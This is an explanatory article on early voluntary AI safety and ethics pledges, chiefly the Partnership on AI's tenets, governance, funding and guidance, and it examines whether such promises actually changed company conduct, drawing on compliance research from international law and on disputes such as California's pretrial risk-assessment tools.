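# Early AI industry safety pledges: the Partnership on AI, OpenAI's commitments to openness, and whether they constrain companies

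## What were the early industry initiatives, and how could a promise constrain a company?

Between 2015 and 2018, companies and research groups that develop artificial intelligence (AI) began to make public promises about safety, openness and accountability that no law required. Such promises are called voluntary commitments, or pledges. The best-known came from OpenAI, the research organisation that later made ChatGPT, and from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies and joined by universities and civil society groups. Governments later asked AI developers for pledges too. Wang, Huang and colleagues observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that much of global AI policy now rests on voluntary action. A company that signs a pledge and then does little faces no penalty.

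### Why developers began to make promises

Deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from data through layers of simulated neurons, had started to beat older methods at translation, speech recognition and image recognition. This progress attracted investment. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that investors had put more than $7.5 billion into AI start-ups since 2011, over $6 billion of it since 2014. The founders of OpenAI (2015) wrote in their launch announcement that they could hardly fathom how much human-level AI might benefit society, or how much damage it might do "if built or used incorrectly".

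In January 2015 leading researchers signed an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, which Galef (2015) summarised in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. That July more than 1,000 people, including Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind, warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons, according to Rappler's *Hawking, Musk seek ban on weaponized artificial intelligence*. Parloff thought the Partnership on AI was at least partly meant to defuse such fears, some about lost jobs and some closer to science fiction.

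By 2018 the complaints were more specific. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) traces the spread of ethics statements to the "techlash", a wave of public anger at large technology companies. Journalists had shown that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users. Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 were from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

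Few laws addressed these complaints. City bans on facial recognition, for example, began only in 2019, in San Francisco and a few other places. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) that the lack of regulation suited the companies. Ochigame distinguished three possibilities for a technology: no legal regulation, mild regulation that calls for technical adjustments, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans it. Ochigame argued that the industry could accept the first two, and that talk of voluntary principles helped it avoid the third.

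### A short chronology

- December 2015: OpenAI launches as a non-profit, with $1 billion in committed donations and a promise to encourage its researchers to publish.
- September 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announce the Partnership on AI.
- January 2017: Researchers and industry figures meeting at Asilomar, California, agree on 23 principles for beneficial AI.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes a charter, and Microsoft (in January) and Google (in June) publish principles for their own AI work.
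- July 2023: Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House; nine more companies sign by July 2024.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.

These initiatives differ in who promised what to whom. The Asilomar principles are hardly a company pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, convened the conference, and its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. The organisers distilled published reports into a draft list, surveyed the attendees, revised the list, put it to small discussion groups and then polled everyone, keeping only principles that at least 90 percent of participants supported. The final list, the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), ranges from research funding to self-improving machines. Individuals sign it, and most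 of the principles state what "should" happen but not who will do it. A typical one reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

People who disagree can sign the same statement when its wording is that broad. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle against assuming firm limits on future AI. He added that it seemed to imply an imminent danger from superhuman machines, and that this was probably a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses.

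The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic and three other companies. In their launch statement (Anthropic, 2023), the founders said they would support safety research, identify good practice and share information about risks with one another and with governments. Only organisations that develop and deploy "frontier models" can join. The statement defines these as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this definition excludes every model that existed at the time. The founders promised an advisory board and said they would consult civil society, but kept the governing seats for companies. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. Amazon and Meta had joined by the time Wang and colleagues wrote.

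The Forum is therefore close to self-regulation, in which companies write, and usually police, their own rules. The Partnership on AI presents itself as a multi-stakeholder initiative, in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments set standards together. Its founders gave themselves five of the ten seats on its first board and set aside the other five for people from universities and nonprofits.

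Critics of both arrangements often speak of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or head off regulation without changing conduct. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), saying companies paid for ethics debates to stall real rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes ethics in such cases as a "reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of treating all moral argument about technology as public relations, because people also use moral argument to judge whether self-regulation is good enough.

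A charge of ethics washing concerns both a company's motives and its conduct. Motives are hard for outsiders to establish, and they may matter less than they seem to, because a promise made purely for show still changes what a company does if the company has to keep it.

### Compliance and effect

A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. Suppose a chatbot company has ten engineers spend three weeks red-teaming each new model before release, which means deliberately trying to make it do harmful things. The company does this because it would lose customers if its chatbot insulted them. In July it publicly promises to red-team its models before release. In September it releases another model, after the same ten engineers have spent the same three weeks on it.

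A company complies with a pledge when its conduct matches what it promised, whatever the reason. The effect of the pledge is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without it. In the example, compliance is perfect but the pledge has no effect.

A promise can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. Suppose the company has never given outside testers access to a model before release, then promises them six weeks with every new model but allows only four. It has broken its promise, but the testers have still had four weeks that they would not otherwise have had, so the broken pledge has had more effect than the one the company kept.

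Scholars of international law have argued over this distinction for decades, because states also choose which promises to sign. *Varieties of Effectiveness* notes that states that obey international law "might have done the same thing anyway." Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, warns that high compliance may be a sign of low effectiveness. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, and reported compliance was almost perfect. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had shut.

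Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why this happens so often. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who concluded that breaches come from vague wording or lack of capacity and call for help instead of punishment. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They compare treaties to the programme of a school orchestra. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. One can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes without also knowing how hard the music was. For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is what they call depth, meaning how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would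 have done without it.

They illustrate the point with a model of two states that each levy a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but in any one round a state gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other state will return to high tariffs for a time. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if the punishment lasts two rounds. If the punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so deeper agreements need heavier penalties.

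The comparison with companies is loose, since a company usually makes its pledge alone, with no treaty partner to retaliate if it breaks it. But the selection problem is, if anything, worse for companies, because states have to bargain over a treaty's text, while a company can often write its own pledge and promise what it already does. If Downs and colleagues are right about penalties, we would expect pledges with weak penalties to require little, or to be abandoned once they require a lot.

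An easy promise can still be worth something. Raustiala cautions against judging compliance from a snapshot, and the same caution applies to judging effect. Suppose that a year later a rival is about to launch, and the chatbot company's managers want to skip red-teaming to get there first. If they do the red-teaming only because they promised to, a pledge that changed nothing last September has begun to constrain them. A pledge constrains a company when it makes the company do something burdensome that it would otherwise have avoided. Constraint is narrower than effect, because a pledge can also change conduct with little burden, for instance by reminding a firm to publish a document it had no reason to withhold.

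### Three tests for a pledge

Three questions help separate promises that could constrain a company from those that could not. They closely match the advice Wang and colleagues give governments, which is to seek precise commitments that the public can verify, and evidence of whether companies acted differently from how they would have acted anyway. Google's AI principles of June 2018 illustrate each question.

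*Is the promise specific enough to be broken?* Google called its principles "concrete standards", but some are more specific than others. Under "Be socially beneficial", it said it would proceed where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. It would be hard to catch Google breaking that promise, because the test is what Google itself believes. Google also said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. "Principal purpose" is open to argument, but an outsider can describe a contract that would plainly break the promise. The chatbot company's pledge also lacks detail. It never said how long red-teaming would last, so the managers could cut it from three weeks to one afternoon and still comply.

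*Can outsiders see whether the company kept it?* Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how anyone would hold the company to the principles, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Military work is hard for outsiders to see, and the public learned of Project Maven only through journalists. Self-reporting is a poor substitute for outside checks. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its whale catches to appear within its quota, so the near-perfect compliance in Raustiala's example may have been partly false. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that self-reporting without external verification is the only accountability mechanism for the pledges that leading AI developers have made since 2023.

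*Did conduct differ from what it would have been anyway?* This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest using either conduct at the time of signing or a continuation of the existing trend as a rough substitute. Both are unreliable in a field that changes as fast as AI. Comparing signers with non-signers raises the selection problem again, since careful companies may be more willing to sign.

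Thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven in April 2018, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract a few days before it published its AI principles. The published principles therefore cannot have caused that decision, and the protests are a much more likely explanation. Evidence that the principles constrained Google would have to come from a later case in which the company wanted a contract but turned it down because of what it had promised.

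## What did the Partnership on AI commit its members to, and what did they adopt?

Google wrote its AI principles alone, while members of the Partnership on AI share eight statements called tenets, which the founders published at the launch. According to the *Tenets*, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them. This wording helps a company that falls short, because the company promised only to try.

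### The eight tenets

Sorting the tenets by their verbs gives a fair idea of how hard each would be to break.

| Tenet | Verb | Content | Could a member break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "will seek" | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible | No, trying is enough |
| 2 | "will educate and listen" | Inform the public, ask for feedback and answer questions | Only by near-total silence |
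| 3 | "are committed" | Open research and dialogue on the implications of AI | Only by refusing all of it |
| 4 | "believe" | AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders | No |
| 5 | "will engage with and have representation from" | Include the business community | The Partnership could, a single member hardly |
| 6 | "will work" | Maximise benefits and address challenges in five ways | In two of the five |
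| 7 | "believe" | People should be able to understand how AI systems operate | No |
| 8 | "strive" | Build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists | No, trying is enough |

Tenets 4 and 7 commit members only to holding an opinion. A company could refuse every outside request for information and still believe that AI research should be accountable. Tenet 3 commits members to openness only about research on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI. A company could comply by paying for a public conference on AI and jobs every year while keeping every detail of its own models secret. The only group guaranteed representation is business, under Tenet 5.

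Tenet 6 has the most content. In three of its five parts, members again promise effort: they will work to protect privacy and security, strive to respect the interests of everyone affected, and work to keep researchers socially responsible, while the other two parts use firmer verbs.

One commitment is "ensuring" that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy. If we read this literally, every member that sells a chatbot breaks it daily, because chatbots invent facts. We therefore can't use it to tell careful companies from careless ones.

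The other is "opposing" uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. An outsider can at least describe a breach of this one. If a member sold face recognition to a government that it knew was using the software to round up a religious minority, few people would accept that the member was opposing human rights violations. Most real cases would be harder to judge, because a company can oppose a use in a speech and keep selling to the customer. International conventions mostly bind states, so the company can also argue that it has violated none. In *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), its account of a meeting that year, the Partnership on AI noted that many companies had not formally committed to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, and that enforcement was inconsistent even among those that had.

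The Partnership itself has opposed a particular system at least once. According to its timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, it published a paper in 2020 against the use of PATTERN, a risk-assessment tool in US federal prisons that it considered racially biased. But PATTERN was a government tool, and no member's product was at stake.

The drafting of the tenets suggests that they were never meant to demand much of members. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who became the board's first chair, described the process in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He had the sense that some companies were putting the words through "some legal review" for their effect on business, but he did not think anyone felt the final wording was a compromise. Perhaps the researchers who wrote it shared the same values. Either way, if direct competitors checked the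 text for its effect on business and none had to give anything up, it probably didn't require any of them to change what they were doing, which means it had little depth in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties.

### How the Partnership works

Apple soon joined the five companies that had announced the Partnership, and six directors from not-for-profit organisations joined the board in 2017, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and not-for-profit directors, according to its *Transparency and Governance* page. Google and DeepMind share one seat. Directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide what a project concludes. The Partnership presents this limit as a safeguard against founders blocking research that hurts their profits.

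The Partnership's not-for-profit board seats have not always gone to people from outside the industry. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, and Dario Amodei, who then worked there, is listed among that year's directors in the tax filings on ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* page. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, cited OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the MacArthur Foundation to Congress as examples of the board's diversity (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*).

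Membership has grown from just over 50 organisations at the time of that testimony to more than 150 in 2026. The partner list in the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the BBC, UNICEF and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. It does not include Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, so one of the leading developers has not promised to uphold the tenets. The board's chair comes from Apple.

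At first the members did most of their work in three working groups, on jobs, on fairness and accountability, and on AI in safety-critical settings such as hospitals. Each had one co-chair from a company and one from a not-for-profit, and more than 120 people took part. Smaller steering committees of invited members and experts now guide the projects, according to the Partnership on AI's *Our Approach*. Organisations can also volunteer to pilot the Partnership's guidance, and they choose which of their systems to improve.

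Companies that join make a yearly payment. The older question-and-answer page calls these payments membership dues, while the governance page calls them charitable contributions and says corporate funding carries no conditions about particular programmes. This prevents a company from paying for a favourable study, though it can still withdraw its funding. The Partnership on AI reports that 53 percent of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47 percent from philanthropy.

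The Partnership's tax filings show how much such a loss might matter. It spent more than it took in every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell from $13.9 million to $6.6 million. In 2024 it had a surplus of about $650,000 on revenue of $9.0 million. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, includes a schedule that gives a rough measure of its dependence on large donors. Contributions over five years came to $33.3 million. About $15.0 million of that was giving by large donors above a threshold of 2 percent of the organisation's total support, or roughly $700,000 per donor. These donors may well include foundations, which the figures do not separate from companies. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) also announced a new $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a group of American foundations. But an organisation with a staff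 of 28 and a few very large donors would take a financial risk by disciplining one of them.

It is not clear whether the Partnership can remove a member. The board must approve every new member, but the governance page doesn't mention a procedure for removing members or a requirement that they report how they uphold the tenets. The bylaws may contain such rules, but the Partnership supplies its governing documents only on request. In the best-known departure, the digital-rights group Access Now resigned in 2020.

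### What companies did with its guidance

The Partnership has also published guidance on particular problems, much of it far more specific than the tenets. Members are free to ignore this guidance, so their use of it is better evidence of what the Partnership has changed than the tenets are, as long as one considers what each company would have done without it.

The best-documented case concerns data enrichment, in which people are paid to label, clean and check the data used to train AI models. Many of these workers have poor conditions and are far from the companies that use the results. The Partnership held workshops on the problem in 2020 and published recommendations in 2021. DeepMind then spent about a year turning the recommendations into company rules.

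Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, describes what changed. Research teams must now:

- pay every worker more than the local living wage;
- run a small pilot before the main project;
- choose suitable workers for the task;
- give them tested instructions or training;
- keep a channel open for their questions.

An internal group reviews each project against these guidelines. It can grant exceptions to most of them, but not to the requirements that workers earn a living wage and have a way to contact the researchers. DeepMind also banned mass rejections without reason, in which a client refuses a large batch of finished tasks, often leaving the workers unpaid. It uses vendors only in regions where workers receive cash instead of vouchers.

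Anyone with access to the payment records could check most of these rules, which makes them much easier to verify than tenet 6, under which members strive "to understand and respect the interests of all parties". However, some platforms reveal only the country a worker lives in, so researchers may use a national average living wage even though living wages vary widely within some countries.

Both published accounts come from the parties involved. Jindal worked for the Partnership, and Paterson and Hawkins wrote *Best practices for data enrichment* (2022) for DeepMind. They report that research teams found the new process efficient and that it made them think harder about the workers. Payslips or interviews with the workers would be stronger evidence.

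DeepMind would probably have written some rules anyway. It had set up an ethics committee for research on human subjects more than three years earlier, its responsibility team had already noticed that rules for volunteers did not fit paid workers, and its researchers were asking for guidance. But the Partnership on AI notes that until then each team had designed its projects largely on its own. Some researchers also objected to the cost and time of the new guidelines. Without the Partnership's paper, it seems less certain that DeepMind would have adopted a living-wage rule with no exceptions. This is the most convincing example of an effect in the Partnership's record. It is weaker evidence that the Partnership constrained DeepMind, because DeepMind's managers expected clear rules and better data to save money in the long run.

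Other developers have been slow to show that they followed. In CSR.dk's *The Supply Chain Risk You Didn’t Know About*, BSR, a sustainable-business group that worked with the Partnership on the issue, called existing private and regulatory approaches insufficient. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* found that model providers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

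Meta seems to have used the Partnership's publication norms more because it agreed with them than because the Partnership influenced it. In a May 2021 white paper, the Partnership made six recommendations for publishing AI research responsibly, an issue OpenAI had made prominent in 2019 by holding back its language model GPT-2. One recommendation was that researchers disclose more about their work, such as the computing power it took. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B a year later, it said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) that it was following the Partnership's guidelines, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST, in releasing its development notes, computing figures and a day-by-day training logbook. Meta published the code and smaller versions of the model openly, and offered the full model to approved researchers for non-commercial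 use.

Meta's disclosure was unusually full and included a logbook that outsiders could read. But Meta had other reasons to publish. It presented the release as part of its existing commitment to open science. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* pointed out that openness would speed up research that Meta wanted to use on its own platforms and would help it attract scarce scientists. Meta also had a flattering figure to report, saying that training OPT-175B had one-seventh the carbon footprint of GPT-3, a comparable OpenAI model.

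Meta had also helped to shape the advice it followed. It was among the organisations consulted for the white paper, according to the Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice*, which quotes Joelle Pineau, managing director of Meta AI, praising the Partnership for bringing together a "diversity of voices". The 2022 tax filing lists Pineau as one of the Partnership's directors. The guidance may have affected what Meta wrote down and released, but Meta would very probably have released the model without it.

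In February 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for synthetic media (images, sound and video generated or altered by AI), with ten organisations as initial supporters. In 2024, sixteen organisations, including Adobe, OpenAI, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, published case studies of how they had applied it, and the Partnership later drew lessons from eighteen case studies. These are the closest the Partnership has come to having its members explain their conduct publicly. However, the supporters submitted the case studies themselves, so readers learn only about the decisions each organisation chose to describe.

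Some of this work would surely have gone ahead without the framework. Meta counts a 2019 contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) among its own earlier initiatives, and the Partnership dates the start of its media work to the same contest. The Partnership may have had a larger effect through talks between members at its 2019 meeting. It says these inspired the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where a file came from. If so, the Partnership's meetings did more than its framework, because a technical standard gives outsiders something to test. But this is the Partnership's own account, and companies worried about deepfakes had reason to seek one another out anyway.

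The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects reports of harm or failure involving AI and doesn't depend on promises from companies. The Partnership counts more than 1,000 reports. Researchers use the database widely. HaystackID's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, used it to count 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more diligent reporting. Somebody else might have built such a database, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now runs a separate monitor. Still, unlike the tenets, the database makes it easier to see how companies behave without asking them first.

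The last major piece of guidance, from 2023, covers the deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Partnership has since reviewed its adoption twice. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Tanjaya and Pratt, reviewed four practices: sharing data on how people use a model, sharing research on its effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It collected over 70 examples of companies and other organisations following them. The second review, the 2026 transparency report, covered 13 model providers and more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It divided the four practices into 19 processes (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*).

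The reviewers found that the leaders had made significant progress on sharing usage data and moderate progress on the rest. Other providers had made only limited progress on reporting incidents. The report rates their progress on sharing usage data as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms, serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are.

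Outside researchers are less positive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and found them especially opaque about how people use their models and with what impact. The fall may partly reflect new questions in the 2025 index. The low scores are also compatible with the Partnership's findings, since the Partnership rated progress and a company can improve a lot from a very low start. But the index gives little reason to think that the 2023 guidance made openness normal.

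Comparing members with non-members could help test the Partnership's influence, since one might expect its guidance to have changed members' conduct more. Of the 13 providers that Smith lists, seven appear on the 2025 partner list (the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six do not (Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI). The published ratings divide providers into leaders and the rest, so they don't make this comparison. Even a clear gap might not be due to the guidance, because most of the members on this list are large American companies that face more public scrutiny than a smaller firm might.

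Tanjaya and Pratt themselves doubted that guidance would be enough. They listed "misaligned incentives" among the barriers and suggested that policymakers explore where rules on documenting impacts are needed. The 2026 report adds that, under voluntary commitments and recent laws, companies increasingly disclose information in private, where the public can't use it.

Governments have also used some of the Partnership's work. The White House cited its project on documenting machine-learning systems in the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the Partnership lists NIST and the US Departments of Labor and State among the bodies that cited its policy work in 2024. In 2025 it contributed to drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A citation can be a mere courtesy, but a recommendation that an official body copies into a rule can apply to companies that never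 joined the Partnership or never meant to follow the recommendation.

### Measuring whether members act

The Partnership promised years ago, when it had nearly 100 partners, to publish regular reports on progress in its members' practices. For its tenth anniversary, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a more systematic approach, with a public tracker called the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual assessment called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. It presented both on 6 July 2026 at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field had plenty of principles but lacked proof.

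Organisations will use the tracker to describe their actions, progress and results. The annual report will then assess whether those actions are producing real-world results. A working group that includes people from outside the membership will guide the report's method.

As of early December 2026, the tracker was not yet public, though the Partnership plans to open it in spring 2027, and no edition of the annual report appears to have come out. One difficulty with the design is that organisations contribute by invitation and describe their own conduct, so a company with a bad year can stay silent. Another is that partners are helping to pay for the work. The early contributors that the Partnership named were BBC StoryWorks, which makes films for clients, and a series on AI run by the think tank New America. Neither develops foundation models. The tracker would become more useful if OpenAI,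 Google and Meta entered specific promises that outsiders could check, and if the annual report listed the ones they had broken.

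## Can outside participants bring industry standards closer to the public interest?

By 2020 more than half of the Partnership on AI's 100-odd members were nonprofits, civic groups or human rights organisations, according to VentureBeat. Their presence supports the Partnership's claim to serve the public as well as the companies that founded it. Whether the claim holds depends on what these outsiders can do as members.

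### Four ways an outsider can matter

Suppose the chatbot company, some of its rivals and a charity that runs a suicide helpline write a standard for how chatbots should respond to people in crisis. The charity could improve the standard by sharing its knowledge, bargaining, monitoring the companies or leaving the group.

The charity can contribute knowledge. Its volunteers may have learned that many callers in danger never mention suicide, which the engineers may not know. To pass this on, the charity needs enough money to spare someone for the meetings. Companies have little reason to resist, since the information improves their product and costs them almost nothing.

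*Bargaining.* The charity might also want a rule that a trained person must be able to take over a conversation within a minute. The companies probably wouldn't choose this themselves because it would be expensive. To get the rule adopted, the charity needs a vote or a veto wherever the members settle the wording, and a seat on a board that only approves strategy won't provide that. It also needs some way to put pressure on the companies, because they can ignore a voluntary standard they dislike.

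Once the companies have adopted the rule, the charity can check whether they follow it. To do this, it needs records that companies don't normally publish, such as how often a person took over and how long users waited.

If the companies ignore the rule, the charity can resign and tell the public why. The threat is credible only if the companies would want the charity to stay and the charity can manage without them, which is hard if it depends on their donations.

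Critics of such bodies reply that outsiders mostly lend legitimacy to standards the companies would have chosen anyway. On this view, a charity makes matters worse by taking part, because the companies drop any rule that would be expensive to follow, publish the rest with the charity's logo on the cover, and show it to legislators who are considering a law.

This objection and the threat of exit both depend on the charity's name being valuable to the companies. Any group whose departure would hurt them also helps them by staying, so we can't tell from a list of respected members whether participation is working. A better test is whether the companies accepted anything they would otherwise have refused. Three disputes from the Partnership's early years give some evidence on this.

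### The dispute over California's bail reform

In 2018 California passed a law, S.B. 10, to replace cash bail with risk assessment. The digital-rights group EFF explained that every county would have to use a statistical tool to rate each arrested person's risk of missing court or committing another crime before trial as low, medium or high. The state's Judicial Council had to write rules for the tools, including rules on bias. That November the Partnership's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council.

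One of these members was the MIT Media Lab, where Rodrigo Ochigame was then a researcher. Ochigame's account in The Intercept quotes internal emails about what followed. From their own research, Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not use such tools to decide whom to jail before trial. The tools learn from records of arrests and convictions, which reflect where the police look as well as who breaks the law. Better statistical methods can't easily correct this, because nobody has a reliable record of crimes that led to no arrest.

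The Partnership's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly, in areas such as sampling bias, staff training and record-keeping. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that the draft seemed to "validate" the tools by treating the problem as a technical one. Another wrote that having MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as members ended up "serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in the Partnership. Nonprofits held half the board seats, but the board does not decide a project's conclusions.

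The staff responded to the criticism by adding that many experts thought courts could never justly detain people on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession".

The full report, which the Partnership on AI announced in *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), is tougher than Ochigame's account suggests. The Partnership called its ten requirements "largely unfulfilled" and urged governments to address them before using the tools any further. An overwhelming majority of the experts it consulted agreed that the existing tools were not ready to help detain people without an individual hearing. The Partnership also advised legislatures to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms as well as with the decisions of human judges. A legislature that did so might reject the tools entirely and pay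 for something simpler, such as reminders of court dates.

But the report did not settle the question that mattered most to the critics, because the Partnership's members could not agree on whether better tools might one day justify detaining someone without a hearing. The Partnership even thought it might be reasonable to use the tools to release more people automatically. Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, recalled in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that it agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts should ever use such tools.

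The report clearly drew on the outsiders' knowledge, but their bargaining achieved less. The Media Lab researchers wanted a recommendation against the tools and got a list of demanding conditions, with a note that experts disagreed. Ochigame argues that this was because the Partnership's advice consistently matched its corporate members' preference for technical adjustments over bans. A more mundane explanation is that 30 to 40 organisations contributed to the report, and a text that so many can accept tends to include only what they agree on.

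Ochigame concedes that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. The outsiders should have had an easy time, because no large member stood to lose sales, but they still didn't get their main demand. Profits from these tools therefore can't explain why they failed. Companies that sold facial recognition might have feared the precedent of rejecting a whole class of AI tools, but Ochigame quotes no company asking for softer wording. Ochigame was also a party to the wider dispute, having volunteered with Critical Resistance, a prison-abolition group that belonged to the coalition fighting jail expansion.

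The fear about legitimacy had some basis. Within days of the report, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had led efforts to study and introduce pretrial tools, published a *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), in which it agreed with the Partnership's principles and argued for validated tools. A supporter of the tools could thus present the report as compatible with its own programme, which would have been much harder if the Partnership had recommended against using the tools.

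Members could still criticise the tools on their own. Human Rights Watch (2018), also a member, told the Judicial Council that its first proposed rules contained "no meaningful safeguards against abuse" of the tools. In a later letter to the council's *Pretrial Reform and Operations Workgroup* (2020), it wrote that it had "unequivocally opposed" any use of them. EFF filed its own comments. In July 2019, 27 academics from Harvard, MIT and other universities also warned the council of the tools' flaws, according to the Daily Journal's *Despite flaws, some continue to push for bail algorithm*. These critics could be blunter than the Partnership because they didn't have to agree on a text with dozens of other organisations.

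California voters rejected S.B. 10 in a November 2020 referendum, so nobody can observe whether the Partnership's requirements would have changed how courts used the tools.

### Staying and leaving

In December 2018 Ochigame and colleagues urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to quit the Partnership. Ochigame wanted academic and nonprofit members to leave, publicly explain why and form a "counter alliance". Ito shared at least some of their complaint, telling David Siegel, the co-chair of a hedge fund, that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" about tools that didn't work well. Ochigame says that in January 2019 Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing".

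The lab stayed anyway. It had independent money from an AI ethics fund it ran with Harvard, which had raised $26 million from foundations and technology investors. But Ito was also looking for new donors among the executives he criticised, and described Siegel as a "potential funder". If Ochigame is right about this, Ito had reasons to stay even though the lab could afford to leave, and the companies had little to fear from his complaints.

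Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019, hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It called ethical principles a first step that governments must back with binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020, writing that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It added that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically.

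In the letter, Access Now also said that it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one. VentureBeat pointed out that some members, including the ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF, had led or supported such bans, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Nonprofits made up a majority of the members, but this did not help the groups that wanted a ban, because the Partnership does not set its positions by member vote.

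Any organization that includes both Amazon and the ACLU will struggle to endorse a ban on something Amazon sells, but that does not make it useless. The complaint that companies didn't change is more serious, though Access Now's letter gave no examples, and a year is a short time to change a large company.

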